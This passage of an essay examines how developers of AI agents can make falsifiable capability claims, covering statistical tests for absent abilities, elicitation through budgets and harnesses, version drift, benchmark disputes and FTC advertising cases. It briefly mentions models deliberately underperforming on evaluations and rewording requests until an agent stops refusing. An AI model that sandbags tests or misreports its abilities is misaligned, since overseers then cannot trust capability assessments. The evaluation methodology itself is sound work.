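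As a remedy, they propose a shared hierarchy of domains and tasks. Developers would have to state where each claim of generality falls in it, such as "web → travel → ticket booking". They suggest basing the upper levels on the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), which divides the economy into sectors, subsectors and industries, and taking the lower levels from the task lists of existing benchmarks. A developer could then guarantee performance at one position, for example that the agent completes bookings on at least 80% of airline websites without human help.

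The invoice agent's position might be "office work → bookkeeping → supplier reconciliation", and the contract's "office work → legal → contract drafting". They share only the "office work" level, so a claim about invoices doesn't cover contracts unless the developer moves it up to that level. The developer may do this, but the claim then becomes much easier to refute because it covers every job under "office work".

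Suppose the hierarchy lists 40 bookkeeping jobs, from payroll to expense claims, and the developer claims that its agent succeeds at least 90% of the time on at least 32 of them. An outsider draws ten jobs at random and gives the agent 50 attempts at each. The agent fails a job if it fails ten or more attempts, and the claim counts as refuted if the agent fails five or more jobs. This rule would wrongly refute a true claim less than 3% of the time. If the agent reached 90% on only 20 of the jobs and nearly always failed the rest, the rule would refute the claim about two times in three.

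Drawing jobs from a hierarchy requires having one first, and NAICS is an awkward starting point for office work. It classifies businesses by what they produce, but businesses as different as bakeries and web hosts do the same office jobs, such as reconciling invoices. Some jobs also have no obvious place in a hierarchy. For example, a letter that disputes an invoice and proposes new payment terms is partly bookkeeping and partly contract drafting. Someone other than the developer should decide where such jobs belong before any test.

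Neighbouring jobs in the hierarchy may not be equally hard, so the developer still has to test a sample of the jobs its claim covers.

### No success in 100 attempts

To mark the edge of the domain, a developer can write "We make no claim about contracts", which is accurate and leaves nothing to refute. Writing that the agent "cannot draft contracts" would be a mistake, because the model inside the agent can very likely draft one, and a single acceptable contract would refute the statement.

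Some customers need a claim of inability because they rely on the agent being unable to do a particular task. For example, a firm's bank feed might show wages as one monthly total, and the owner might want to be sure that staff can't use the agent to work out what a colleague earns. AI laboratories make the same kind of claim when they say their models can't help people build weapons.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, treat such claims as a one-sided statistical test. The tester picks a threshold $p_0$, the lowest success rate that would matter, and starts by assuming that the agent reaches it. The agent then makes $n$ independent attempts and succeeds $k$ times. The tester may conclude that the true rate is below $p_0$ only if so few successes would be very unlikely at $p_0$:

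$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p_0^{\,i} (1-p_0)^{n-i} \le \alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error, often 5%. If the agent never succeeds, the left side is $(1-p_0)^n$. An agent with a true success rate of 3% would fail all 100 attempts about 4.8% of the time, so 100 failures in 100 attempts put the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%, with 95% confidence. They aren't enough to rule out 2%, because an agent with that rate would fail all 100 attempts 13% of the time. If the agent succeeds once in 100 attempts, the upper limit rises to 4.7%.

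| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate still allowed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Whether a 3% success rate is low enough depends on how many attempts people can make. Someone who can make 50 attempts and recognise a right answer has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance below 5%, the success rate has to be about 0.1%, and establishing this takes nearly 3,000 attempts without a success. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several well-known negative results were based on too few attempts to support the policy claims made alongside them.

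They also offer a procedure that takes up to 40% fewer attempts on average if the ability is absent. After each attempt, the tester compares how probable the results so far would be at the threshold and at some much lower rate, and stops when the ratio passes a limit fixed in advance. Testing many abilities at once raises the number of attempts needed for each. With ten abilities, a cautious tester divides the 5% risk by ten, and 100 failures on each then rule out only success rates above 5.2%.

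As with the months of invoices, the attempts have to be independent, so the pay test needs 100 firms.

### When better tools change the answer

The 3% limit applies only to the agent as the tester ran it. If the agent always runs out of its budget before finishing, its true success rate under that budget is zero, so a measured rate near zero is correct. The agent might still succeed most of the time with a larger budget. Running 10,000 attempts instead of 100 would lower the limit to 0.03%, but this only reduces the statistical error and doesn't correct for weak elicitation.

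In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much a model's token budget can affect its score. They gave six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, far more tokens than testers usually allow, summarised old context so that the models could keep going, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points to the average score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points.

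The FrontierMath average comes from only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. An answer counted if any submission was right, and in half the runs the model received automatic feedback on whether it had succeeded. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points. The generous scoring is appropriate for a claim of inability, since one right answer may be all someone needs. Larger budgets don't always help much. On SWE-bench Pro, where the usual budget is already large, nearly doubling it added 0.3 points.

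An agent's measured performance also depends on its harness. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three harnesses on GAIA's general-assistant tasks. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between its best and worst harness. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14. The simplest harness also had somewhat different tools, which may explain part of the gap. Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, gained the most from the structured harnesses at that level, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Developers therefore can't assume that a strong model's score in one harness is the best it can achieve.

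In the pay test, access to a spreadsheet and a list of start dates could determine whether the agent can estimate someone's pay. If the wage total rises by £2,600 in the month when one person joins, that rise is a good estimate of the person's pay. An agent that refuses on privacy grounds may still be able to do the sum. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among the large AI developers, advises testers to separate refusals and deliberate underperformance from lack of ability. Some developers keep versions of a model with fewer restrictions for this purpose.

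Sources disagree about how much a failure shows about an agent's limits. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. *Safety Cases* (2024) accepts arguments from inability if the developer shows a large margin of safety. The margin is needed because someone may build a better harness after the release. UK AISI, where most of McFadyen's team work, similarly holds that such arguments are good for weak systems, but that confidence in them should fall as results approach the threshold.

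Sceptics are right that no test can show an agent "cannot" do a task under any method, since nobody can test methods that don't exist yet. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly a limit can go out of date. The best were under 1% in March 2026 and at 100% by November, although new models as well as new harnesses produced that rise. A developer can still state a limit for a given amount of effort. That limit is more useful if the developer also reports partial progress, because a success rate of zero doesn't show whether the agent is one step from the answer or nowhere near it. If the agent keeps noticing the jump in the wage total but forgets to subtract the employer's taxes, a small improvement could be enough for it to succeed.

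### "Not achieved with this effort, by this date"

Researchers often leave out the qualifications on a negative result, and readers tend to forget the ones they include. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026, *Frontier Lag*) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text they could examine gave the evaluation date, and 21.2% of those on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. A doctor can end up hearing that "AI can't diagnose" when the finding was that one cheap model failed at diagnosis without tools. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of the conclusions would change. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting what was tested and how.

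A developer can build the qualifications into the claim itself by writing "not achieved with this effort, by this date" where it would have written "cannot". With invented results, the pay claim could read:

> In tests that ended on 20 November 2026, version 3.1 did not work out any employee's monthly pay to within 5% from a bank feed that shows wages as one total. We made one attempt at each of 100 firms in each of three set-ups: the harness we ship, that harness with a spreadsheet and a code tool, and the second set-up with employees' start dates added. Each attempt could use 10 million tokens, and two engineers spent a week improving the instructions. When the agent declined to answer, we reworded the request until it tried. We claim, until 20 May 2027, that the success rate is below 4% in each set-up. The claim is false if an outsider repeats the test at 100 new firms before that date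 and the agent succeeds at ten or more in any set-up.

The limit is 4% instead of 3% because three set-ups share the 5% risk of error. If the true rate were 4% in all three, the outsider would have about a 2% chance of seeing ten or more successes in at least one of them. The owner can also see what the developer didn't try, such as giving the agent last year's staff budget.

The claim needs an expiry date because claims that an agent can't do something go out of date even when the agent stays the same. The Frontier Model Forum notes that elicitation methods often improve quickly after a model's release, and suggests either leaving a buffer for better methods or treating results as valid for a limited time. Six months is a guess, and a developer in a fast-moving field should probably choose a shorter period.

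### The same name on a changed agent

A positive claim usually goes stale because the developer changes the product. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) dates three changes to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The names of the agent and its models stayed the same throughout. On 4 March 2026, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the program appear frozen. On 26 March, it released a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the agent had less and less memory of why it had made its choices as it worked. On 16 April, the company added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more.

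Users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Anthropic had reversed or fixed the three changes behind these problems by 20 April. Customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API with their own harnesses were unaffected. A capability claim about "Opus 4.6" could therefore have stayed true while the same claim about Claude Code became false.

Testing before release didn't prevent this. The caching bug got through code reviews, automated tests and internal use. The new instruction had passed several weeks of tests, and a 3% drop showed up only after the complaints, in one evaluation from a broader set. Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions.

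An agent can also get worse when neither its model nor its harness has changed. In August and September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude degraded some of its answers. One of them affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), dates one bug in Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September. A customer who tested the model only in July and late September would have missed the degradation.

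These cases let us compare three remedies: an identifier for each version, a new test after each named change, and an expiry date that forces regular retests.

| What went wrong | Would a new identifier have shown a change? | Would a test after the change have caught it? | Would regular retests have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | Yes, if it covers settings | Yes; Anthropic measured slightly lower performance beforehand and accepted it | Probably, with enough tasks |
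| Caching bug | Yes, if it covers the harness | Only with sessions left idle for an hour | Only with such sessions |
| Limit on words | Yes, if it covers the instructions | Only with a broad set of tests | Only with a broad set |
| Faults in serving the model | No | No, unless server changes count as named changes | Yes, if frequent and the effect is large |

Identifiers are the easiest remedy, and the others depend on them, but some model names don't refer to a fixed version. Starace had to use dated identifiers for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 because their undated names are aliases, which a provider can point at another version. Anthropic's newer undated names do each refer to one fixed version. Google's preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro offered no way to fix the version. A developer who builds an agent on such a preview can't promise that a given version of the agent will be the same next month.

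Retests, like the earlier checks, find large drops much more easily than small ones. To detect a fall from 95% to 92% reliably, the developer of the invoice agent would need to test it on about 1,000 months of invoices before the change and a separate 1,000 after it. Reusing the same months would reduce the number needed. Suppose a serving fault cut the success rate to 80%. If each weekly check covered 50 months and flagged ten or more failures, at least one of two checks would catch the fault about four times in five.

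Expiry dates and version numbers can also become an escape route. If each claim covers one version, and the developer releases a new version every fortnight, no outsider can finish a test before the claim lapses. The accountants' association plans to test version 3.1 from January to June 2027, and its rule counts any other configuration as a failure. The developer would have to freeze the agent for six months or break its own claim with the first update. A better arrangement attaches the claim to the product name and makes the developer responsible for keeping it true:

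> This claim covers every version we sell under this name until 30 June 2027. Each version has a public identifier, which changes whenever we change the model, the instructions, the tools, the permissions or a default setting. Before such a change reaches customers, we run the new version on 400 stored months and publish the result. Every week we run the current version on 50 more. If we withdraw the claim for a new version, we announce it before the release, and the claim still applies to every month that earlier versions reconciled.

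The association would then accept any published version in its test and record which one handled each month. Results on the stored months only warn of a possible problem, and the claim is still judged on fresh months. An urgent security fix can't wait for a test on 400 months of records. The developer can release it at once and suspend the claim until the results are in, so that the bookkeeper knows to check the agent's matches by hand.

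## Can outsiders check, and what follows when a claim fails?

The developer of version 3.1 has promised to run every new version on 400 stored months of invoices and publish the result. Suppose it publishes a result of 95% next spring. The claim is refutable, because anyone with the stored invoices could repeat the test and show if the figure was wrong, but only the developer has them.

Readers of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra had the same problem in September 2026. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page. The page first listed the model's hallucination rate (how often it makes things up) as 4.2%, then as 2% a few hours later, and as 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI explained that most scores vary by a few percentage points and that it had corrected the page to show its best estimates. That may well be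 true, but the test is internal, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether 2% or 4.2% is right. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Forlini that the model's system card doesn't even give the number of test items.

The page's score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, also changed, from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. That tier has only 41 unpublished problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, so the scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 right answers. Outsiders have a better chance of settling this disagreement because Epoch AI runs the test itself on many companies' models.

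### How often anyone checks

Reuel and Hardy also worked on a much wider audit, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), which merged public records of test results into one database. In June 2026 the database held about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For each combination of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the researchers looked for the basic settings needed to repeat the test. These were the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum output length. For agents, they also looked for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

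At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were always missing. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them.

A missing setting means the database has no entry for it. The developer may have reported it in a footnote that nobody copied into the database, and some reasoning models don't let users set a temperature. Even a complete entry may not be enough to repeat the test, since the researchers didn't require details such as the hardware.

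Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so nearly all the scores lack a second measurement to compare them with. That party is usually an outsider, such as the operator of a leaderboard, rather than the model's developer. Results that came only from developers were most common on agent benchmarks, where they made up only 15.1%.

Second measurements often differ from the first. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which at least two organisations had scored the same model on the same benchmark with the same metric. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. For example, three organisations tested GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and got scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. Among all model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporter, a much smaller share, 7.2%, had any such difference. There are about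 900 of these pairs, and most apparently have no metric that two organisations both used.

The 51.9% is not a rate of false claims. The threshold doesn't allow for chance. If an agent has a 90% chance of reconciling each month, its scores on two honest runs of 100 months would differ by more than 5 points about one time in five. The two tests may also have used different set-ups, or even different models. One of the largest gaps is for Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% in one organisation's test and 61.8% in another's. That name covers models of several sizes, so if the two organisations tested different sizes, the scores don't conflict. The database is also not a random sample of published results. The audit shows that outsiders seldom have what they need to check a score, but it can't show how many scores would fail the check.

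### A score for a model that nobody could buy

When an outsider gets a different result, the developer can often point to a difference in conditions. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10%.

Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the conditions differed. According to BusinessGhana, Epoch AI said that it had used a later set of 290 problems, that OpenAI had probably used an earlier set of 180, and that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computing power. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version on its own puzzles, said that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for use in products, and that every released version used less computing power. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company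 had optimised the released model for speed and practical use.

These differences kept the claim from being refuted, which was partly fair, since OpenAI had said at launch that the figure came from settings that used a lot of computing power. Its chart also had a second bar for o3, at under 10%, though OpenAI didn't explain why the two bars differed.

But the rescued claim was of little use, because customers never got the model that scored 25% and outsiders couldn't test it unless OpenAI invited them. ARC Prize, one of the few invited, found that the preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with limited computing and 88% without the limit, so the amount of computing mattered. If OpenAI had written "a preview that we may not release scored 25%", Epoch AI's result would not have been surprising.

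### Twenty jobs for Devin

Cognition launched Devin, a coding agent, in March 2024. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) called it "a tireless, skilled teammate" that could carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions". Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86% of the problems in the software benchmark SWE-bench.

A team at the AI company Answer.AI spent a month giving Devin 20 jobs from its own work. The team reported in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025) that the agent succeeded at three, failed at 14 and gave inconclusive results on three. It copied data from one online service to another without trouble. But it spent more than a day trying to put several applications on a single hosting deployment, which the host doesn't allow, and invented features that didn't exist.

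The trial's three successes in 20 jobs did not refute the published number, because an agent that resolves 13.86% of problems should succeed at about that rate. The trial was also too small to test the number well, since three successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 38%, and the jobs differed from those in SWE-bench. Nor could the trial refute "skilled teammate", because Wu had set no standard for it. But buyers who took the phrase to mean that Devin would succeed at most ordinary jobs did learn that they were wrong.

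Answer.AI had no fixed success criterion either. The team counted some research notes as a success although the code in them was partly wrong, and it counted a debugging job as inconclusive although Devin never found the cause. Three of the failures involved nbdev, a programming tool the team relies on, and Cognition could have argued that most customers don't use it.

The team also complained that it couldn't predict which jobs would succeed, even when they resembled earlier successes. This complaint was probably more important to a buyer, because an agent that succeeds at 15% of jobs can be useful if its owner knows in advance which jobs those are.

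### The browser that didn't compile

A similar dispute broke out in January 2026 over a much more ambitious project. Cursor, which makes coding software, announced that hundreds of agents had spent nearly a week building a web browser from scratch and had written more than a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run without human intervention (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*).

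Cursor had published the code, so anyone could try it. Two days after the announcement, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code didn't compile, meaning a computer couldn't turn it into a working program. The blogger found that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Three days later, after Cursor had added instructions for building the browser, Willison followed them and got a working window, as he describes in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026). Google's home page and his own site looked mostly right, with some obvious glitches.

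Both outsiders were right about the version they tried. The claim that the browser "kind of works" therefore survived because the version changed, though very little could refute that phrase anyway. As embedding-shapes noted, Cursor's own post never said outright that the browser worked. The more interesting claim, about human intervention, remains unsettled. If people at Cursor repaired the code between the two tests, Willison's success is weaker evidence of what the agents did alone. Cursor could have prevented the argument by naming one saved version, confirming that no person had edited it, and listing a few pages that the browser would display.

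Still, the published code let outsiders find the problem in two days and confirm the repair three days later, whereas the dispute over o3 took four months to surface. embedding-shapes also proposed that the browser should at least compile and display a very simple page, a sensible minimum standard that Cursor's browser met within the week.

### Open tests and hidden tests

Publishing the material works well for a browser, because nobody can pass by memorising the answer. But a published benchmark's tasks can end up in a model's training data. Suppose the accountants' association published its MonthEnd test, and 30% of the months ended up in an agent's training data. If the agent got all of those right and 90% of the rest, it would score 93%, enough to meet the developer's promise of at least 92.5%.

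Hiding the tasks makes this much less likely, but outsiders then have to trust whoever keeps them. In June 2026, for example, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Companies had been quoting scores on the faulty version for a year and a half, including both of the disputed scores for o3. Readers couldn't have found most of these errors, because even now only 12 of the 338 problems are public.

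Some developers may still have access to a hidden benchmark. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems it commissioned. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see those problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI holds back. OpenAI's competitors don't have this access. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but an outsider who suspects it did can't check.

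There are also designs between the two extremes:

| Design | Can outsiders rerun it? | Can developers train on it? | Who can find errors in the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks public | Yes | Yes | Anyone |
| All tasks hidden | No | Only if tasks leak | The keeper |
| Hidden, with a public sample | Only the sample | Only the sample, unless others leak | The keeper; anyone for the sample |
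| New tasks each round, published afterwards | Yes, after the round | Not before the round | Anyone, after the round |

The last design is the best in principle, and school mathematics contests have used it for decades. But if two accountants each spend two hours on a month, 400 new months take 1,600 hours of work per round. One round may also be harder than the last, which makes scores from different years difficult to compare. A worse problem for invoices is that no firm wants its suppliers' bank details published. MonthEnd therefore has to stay hidden, and its users need a keeper they can trust.

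In July 2026, NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which it describes as a neutral testing service (NIST, 2026). Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task, and learn how leading models do on it. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on data they can't have trained on. A public leaderboard will list the dataset, task, metric, score and uncertainty for each model. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* links the timing to growing pressure for independent tests.

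The programme began with three tests and the results of a single model. NIST's *FAQs* lists the subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in videos. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests but gives no dates. It also warns against expecting a model to do equally well on new data and tasks, or treating a result as an endorsement.

This deals well with the problem of leaks but only partly with the problem of trust. NIST doesn't sell models, so it has less reason than a developer to favour one, but even a neutral keeper can have a faulty answer key. Participation is voluntary, so a developer that expects a poor score can stay away. The programme is also set up to test models, whereas a small firm buys a model inside a harness. The accountants' association could offer MonthEnd to NIST as a data provider, but version 3.1 would need a test that accepts whole products.

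### Evidence before the advertisement

In all these disputes, a critic had to show that a claim was false. US advertising law instead requires sellers to have evidence for a factual claim before they make it. An outsider who can't run the test can still ask a regulator to find out whether the seller ran it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, applied it to Workado, a company that advertised its detector of AI-written text as more than 98% accurate across all types of text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the model behind the detector had learned to classify only academic writing, while customers mostly submitted marketing copy. On AI-written text that wasn't academic, the detector was correct about 53% of the time.

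Unlike OpenAI, Workado couldn't appeal to a difference in conditions. A 98% rate on essays might have been consistent with 53% on marketing copy, but the advertisement covered "all types". Specifying which kinds of text the detector was meant for would have made the claim narrower and perhaps defensible.

The 53% figure also needs a definition. An FTC official said that the product "did no better than a coin toss", which would follow if 53% were its accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text. But the FTC's legal summary gives 53% as the accuracy on AI-written text alone. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human text would be right 76.5% of the time on an equal mixture. Both figures are far below the advertised 98%, so the case against the advertisement holds under either definition.

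Workado settled, and the FTC made the order final in August 2025. The company may not advertise the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, which it must keep. It must also describe that evidence on its website within a day of making a claim. Each violation can cost the company up to $53,088.

The FTC's case against DoNotPay shows that a regulator can act against a claim without proving it false. DoNotPay advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check the chatbot's work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

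One group also asked the FTC to require testing and audits of DoNotPay's product. The FTC (2025) declined because it considered the duty to have evidence enough. That evidence must be "sufficient in quality and quantity" by the standards of the relevant field. The law firm Crowell & Moring points out in its note on Workado, *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), that those standards are still developing for AI products.

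The rule is stricter than falsifiability. A claim can survive the developer's decision rule with little evidence in its favour, but the developer still couldn't advertise it. The invoice agent's results on the model card are good evidence for a 90% rate overall, but weak support for promising 90% on French scans in euros, where the agent failed five of 50 months.

The card's prediction for firms with several bank accounts is easy to refute, but it is probably unsubstantiated as an advertisement because the developer has tested no such firms. The developer can keep the prediction by labelling it as a prediction that is "not yet tested" and leaving those firms out of the advertised rate.

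### Fact and praise

The duty to have evidence covers only factual claims, such as "Reconciles 98% of months." It doesn't cover what lawyers call puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that reasonable buyers wouldn't take it as a statement of fact, such as "The assistant you'll wonder how you lived without."

Regulators can treat a claim as factual even when no result could contradict it. A critic has to work with the claim's wording, whereas a regulator considers what customers will understand by it. "Robot lawyer" has no threshold, so a critic can't say which result would refute it, but the FTC treated it as a promise that the product could stand in for a lawyer. California similarly found that the name "Autopilot" misled Tesla's customers. "Handles your small firm's invoices" would probably count as a factual claim too, because a bookkeeper would expect the agent to do the job.

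The National Advertising Division, an industry body that examines advertisements, reviewed Microsoft's advertising for its Copilot assistant as part of its routine monitoring. The case shows how much a claim's implied meaning matters. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Microsoft Copilot Claims Supported* (2025) reports that Microsoft had evidence for some claims about what the software does, but that the reviewers recommended changes to some claims about productivity and a feature called Business Chat.

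One Microsoft claim was that 67%, 70% and 75% of users said they were more productive after six, ten and more than ten weeks, respectively. Users may well have said so, but according to BBB National Programs' *Monthly Case Report Summary* (2025), the study showed only that they felt more productive, which was a poor fit for an objective claim. The reviewers recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or make its basis clear. Someone who checked only the literal wording would have passed the claim. The developer of the invoice agent would have the same problem if it advertised that "80% of bookkeepers say it saves them time" without measuring any hours.

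The National Advertising Division (2025) closed the case with some claims substantiated and others modified or discontinued. Companies don't have to follow its recommendations, so it has less power than the FTC, but it can act on a misleading impression before anyone has lost money.

A cautious developer might decide to publish no numbers. Workado's 98% claim gave the FTC a specific figure to test, and vaguer wording would have made the case harder. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid checkable claims. Vague claims can also lead to enforcement, as the DoNotPay case shows, but regulators bring few cases. Buyers can do more to change this incentive by treating a missing number as a bad sign.

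### Agents reach the regulators

The FTC has also begun to act against sellers of agents. The FTC (2025) sued Air AI, which sold a "conversational AI" that it said could replace human customer service staff. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that Air AI also advertised the product as able to work autonomously. The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement that bans Air AI from marketing business opportunities. The FTC had accused the company of misrepresenting how well its products performed, but also of inventing likely earnings and falsely promising refunds.

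In January 2026, the FTC settled with Growth Cave, which had allegedly claimed that its "AI software" would do nearly all the work of setting up an online course. According to Everything-PR, a marketing news site, this was one of several allegations in a case about a business scheme that cost consumers nearly $50 million.

Both cases confirm that "the AI does it for you" is a claim about performance. They are less informative about ordinary software companies because the FTC accused both sellers of promising income that customers never received. Neither case shows what would happen to a developer that advertised a 95% success rate in good faith and delivered 85%.

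### A remedy in the claim itself

A small firm can't wait for the FTC, and most failed claims will never interest a regulator. The developer can instead promise access and a remedy in advance:

> Anyone may test version 3.1 against this claim and publish the result. Testers may buy accounts under any name, and we will refund the price. Our website describes the evidence we had on the day we first made the claim, and we will keep the full records for five years. If the association's test of 200 months contradicts the claim, we will remove it from our advertising within seven days, tell every customer, and refund all fees for the period it covered.

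Anonymous accounts matter because a developer that recognises a tester could give that tester a better agent than customers get. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had raised the scores of its Llama 4 model by testing an internal version. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini recounts.

The refund makes a false claim much more expensive for a developer than a true one. Under the association's rule, a developer whose agent truly reconciles 90% of months can expect to lose less than 2% of the fees, while one whose agent reconciles only 80% can expect to lose about 97%. A developer might still be unable to pay, as the defendants in the Growth Cave case were, so the association could ask for a deposit before it starts the test.
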